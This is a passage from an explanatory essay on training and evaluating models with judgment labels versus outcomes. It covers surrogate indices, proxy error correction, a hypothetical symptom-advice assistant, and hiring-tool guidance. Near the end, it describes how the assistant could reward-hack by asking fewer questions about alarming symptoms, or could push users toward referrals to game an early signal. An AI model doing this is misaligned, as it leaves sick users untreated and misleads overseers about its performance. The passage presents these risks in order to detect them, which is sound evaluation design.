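The key assumption in using outcomes to correct judgments is that the cases with outcomes are like the rest of the pool, which random sampling ensures. Suppose interviewers overrate all applicants by .3 on average but overrate the people the firm hires by only .1. Subtracting the hires' average error from every rating would still leave applicants overrated by .2 on average. Reweighting can help if the firm knows how the two groups differ. If a statistical model supplies the judgments, the developer must train it on data separate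 from the sample used for the correction, or its errors in that sample will look too small.

The method also corrects regression coefficients, so a firm could use it to train a simple scoring formula as well as to estimate an average.

### Forecasting a late outcome from early signs

When an outcome takes too long to observe, a developer can use old data to fit a model that predicts it from several early signs. Athey and colleagues call such a prediction a *surrogate index*. To test a new version, the developer randomly assigns users to it or to the current one, records the early signs, and compares the average predictions for the two groups.

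Suppose 60% of the users who return to a service within a week are still active six months later, compared with 20% of the others. A new version raises the share who return from 50% to 60%. The index then predicts that the share still active after six months will rise from 40% to 44%.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the method's assumptions. The comparison between the two groups must be fair. The method also requires *surrogacy*, which means that once we know the early signs and users' background, knowing which version they had doesn't help us predict the late outcome any better. It also requires *comparability*, which means that early signs predict the late outcome in the same way in the old data and the new experiment.

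Surrogacy fails if the new version brings people back by flattering them and they later tire of it. If only 50% of its returning users are still active after six months, the true share falls to 38%, although the index predicted a rise. Researchers call this reversal the *surrogate paradox*. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that surrogacy can fail even when the new version affects the late outcome only through the early signs. For example, people with more free time may use a service more in the first week and also stay longer. The old data then exaggerate how much increasing first-week use will improve retention.

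*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities have learned about forecasting long-run effects from short-run results. Many doubted that the assumptions behind these forecasts held on their own platforms. But they agreed that short-run and long-run effects usually have the same sign, and that the short-run value of the target metric is often hard to beat as a forecast of its long-run value. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

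Reversals were more common when a change affected the quality of content. When Facebook removed some quality terms, including one against clickbait, from its ranking for a random group of users, the group was more active after a month but less active after two years. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing substitutes for a well-run long-term experiment. A developer who uses an index should therefore run some long-term experiments to check it.

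### Modeling how a proxy goes wrong

A developer may have plenty of outcomes of the wrong kind, such as recorded diagnoses when the goal concerns actual illness. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, correct such a proxy with an explicit model of its errors. If $q$ is the true chance of illness, $\alpha$ the chance that a healthy person gets a diagnosis and $\beta$ the chance that a sick person doesn't, then the chance of a recorded diagnosis is

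$$p = (1-\beta)\,q + \alpha\,(1-q), \quad\text{so}\quad q = \frac{p-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}.$$

If doctors miss half of all cases of an illness and never diagnose it in a healthy person, a recorded rate of 4% implies a true rate of 8%. To find the rates of missed cases and false diagnoses, the developer needs outside knowledge, such as a group known to have the illness, a group known not to have it, or a good estimate of how common it is.

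The method allows error rates to differ depending on the decision made. Guerdan and colleagues found that this mattered when they reanalyzed data on health-care costs as a sign of medical need. Among patients without high need, 37% of those outside the program that offered extra help had high costs, compared with 64% of those inside it, probably because closer supervision leads to more treatment.

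The correction's key assumption is that the error rates are the same for everyone who received the same decision. The estimates of those rates also have to be accurate. In a simulation where the proxy missed 40% of true cases and had no false alarms, a model trained on the proxy was right 51% of the time. The correction raised this to 74% with the true error rates but only 69% with estimated ones. When both error rates were 20%, the uncorrected model was right 75% of the time and the model corrected with estimated rates only 67%. There was little to correct in that case because equal error rates don't change whether someone's chance of illness is above or below 50%.

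### An illustration: advice on whether to see a doctor

The numbers in this hypothetical example are invented. A developer wants to train an assistant that asks people about their symptoms and advises them either to get medical care promptly or to wait. The goal is that people who need prompt care get it and few others make needless visits. After consulting patients and doctors, the developer decides that missing one person who needs prompt care is as bad as causing 19 needless visits. The assistant should therefore advise prompt care whenever the chance that someone needs it is above 1 in 20, or 5%.

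| | User approval | Doctor's rating | Later diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it arrives | Immediately | Within days | Within 30 days |
| Main fault | Rewards reassurance | Doctors see only the conversation and may be too cautious | Missing for people who never see a doctor |
| Use in this design | Wording only | Most of the training | Correcting the doctors, and a separate test |

User approval is the easiest label to collect, but it is a bad measure of whether the advice is right. Someone with chest pain may be grateful to hear that it is probably indigestion, even if that is wrong. The developer therefore asks users only whether they understood what to do next, and uses their answers to choose between responses that give the same advice.

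For the main label, doctors read 20,000 conversations a month with the assistant's advice hidden and mark whether each person needed prompt care. At five minutes per conversation, this would take about ten full-time doctors. The developer has some conversations read by two doctors to measure how well they agree.

Diagnoses in medical records can mislead as labels because the assistant's advice affects which ones are recorded. Suppose the assistant tells 1,000 people to wait and 50 of them need prompt care. If half of those 50 see a doctor anyway, the records will include only 25 of the mistakes. The formula for correcting a proxy recovers the true 50 if it uses the right error rate. But suppose that among people who live far from a clinic, only one in five of those who need prompt care see a doctor. Their records will include 10 mistakes per 1,000 people, and the same correction will give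 20 instead of 50. A model trained on these figures would rate people far from clinics as healthier and tell more of them to wait.

So the developer picks 4,000 users at random each month and offers them an examination, whatever the assistant advised. After 30 days, doctors who don't know the advice decide whether each person had needed prompt care. Because the label records whether someone needed care, not whether they came to harm, it remains valid even if an examination prevents a serious illness. The developer uses 2,000 of these cases to correct the doctors' ratings and the rest only for testing. Some people will decline the examination, so the developer also has to check whether they differ from those who accept in the advice they received or their distance from a clinic.

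Suppose the doctors who read the conversations marked 250 of the first 2,000 people as needing care. Follow-up shows that 100 of those 250 needed care, as did 10 of the 1,750 the doctors hadn't marked. A marked person has a 40% chance of needing care, and an unmarked person has a chance of about 0.6%. The developer can train the assistant on these chances and the 5% threshold instead of treating the doctors' marks as correct.

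The developer can also make the correction for narrower groups, such as people with headaches, but the samples soon become too small. If 2 of 60 marked people with headaches needed care, the estimated chance of need is about 3%, which suggests advising people with headaches to wait. But the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 11%, so the developer should collect several months of cases before changing the advice.

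The 2,000 test cases are meant to catch reward hacking. The doctors read conversations that the assistant helped to shape, so it could learn to ask fewer questions about alarming symptoms, which would make people seem healthier than they are. Its rewards would then rise, while the examinations would reveal more people it had wrongly told to wait. About 110 people in the test group need prompt care, so an increase from 10% to 20% in the share the assistant misses would only just be detectable in a month.

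Thirty days is too short for some illnesses, including many cancers. The developer could use referral to a specialist as an early sign, but the assistant might learn to tell people to insist on a referral, which would break the surrogacy assumption. The developer could check for this by following a smaller group for a year or two.

### What professional guidance asks of AI-based assessments

In hiring, professional guidance already covers several of the eight requirements. In May 2026 SIOP announced the CHRO Association's guide for employers, *How to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence (AI) Based Employment Tools from Vendors*. The association represents chief human resources officers. SIOP's charitable foundation convened the experts who wrote the guide.

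The guide tells employers to demand statistical evidence that a tool's scores predict job performance, turnover or another outcome that matters to them. The evidence should come from several studies with more than one criterion, including one study in the employer's own organization. Vendors should also show that scores are consistent and that the people they used to develop the tool resemble the employer's applicants, and they should report how scores differ by gender and race. The guide warns against success stories and selected results and opposes automatic rejection without human oversight.

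The guide is less strict about the choice between judgments and outcomes. The CHRO Association says a recruiting tool should ideally predict applicants' job performance, but that predicting how recruiters would judge their résumés is enough. A model that copied biased recruiters could easily meet that minimum. The guide's glossary gives past hiring decisions as its example of "ground truth." The guide's thirteen questions for vendors don't cover whether the supervisors who supplied the performance ratings had seen the tool's scores, so an employer who follows the guide should add that question.

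### When no outcome settles what counts as success

Some disagreements would remain even with perfect outcome data. Suppose the developer of the medical assistant tests two versions on similar groups of 2,000 people. Version A misses 10 people who need care and causes 400 needless visits. Version B misses 20 and causes 100. The two are equal if a missed case counts as much as 30 needless visits, A is better if it counts for more, and B is better if it counts for less. No further data on diagnoses can show how much a missed case should count.

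The developer can at least find out whether the disagreement affects the choice. If everyone she consults gives a figure below 30, they all prefer B, even if they disagree about the exact number. If their figures fall on both sides of 30, she has to choose whose view to follow. She should then publish the weight along with the separate counts of missed cases and needless visits. Otherwise the weight will be combined with those counts in a single reward, and users won't be able to see or challenge it.

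Other tasks have no later event to wait for. Whether a comment is offensive depends partly on who reads it, and Guerdan and colleagues note that labels for such tasks can vary substantially with the identity of the raters. Adding raters from a group measures that group's views more precisely, but doesn't show that the group's views should determine the label. For these tasks, a judgment label may be the most direct evidence available, as long as the developer records whose judgment it is. A platform that wants to know whether its older users find a comment offensive should ask them rather than count later complaints, which would be a worse measure.
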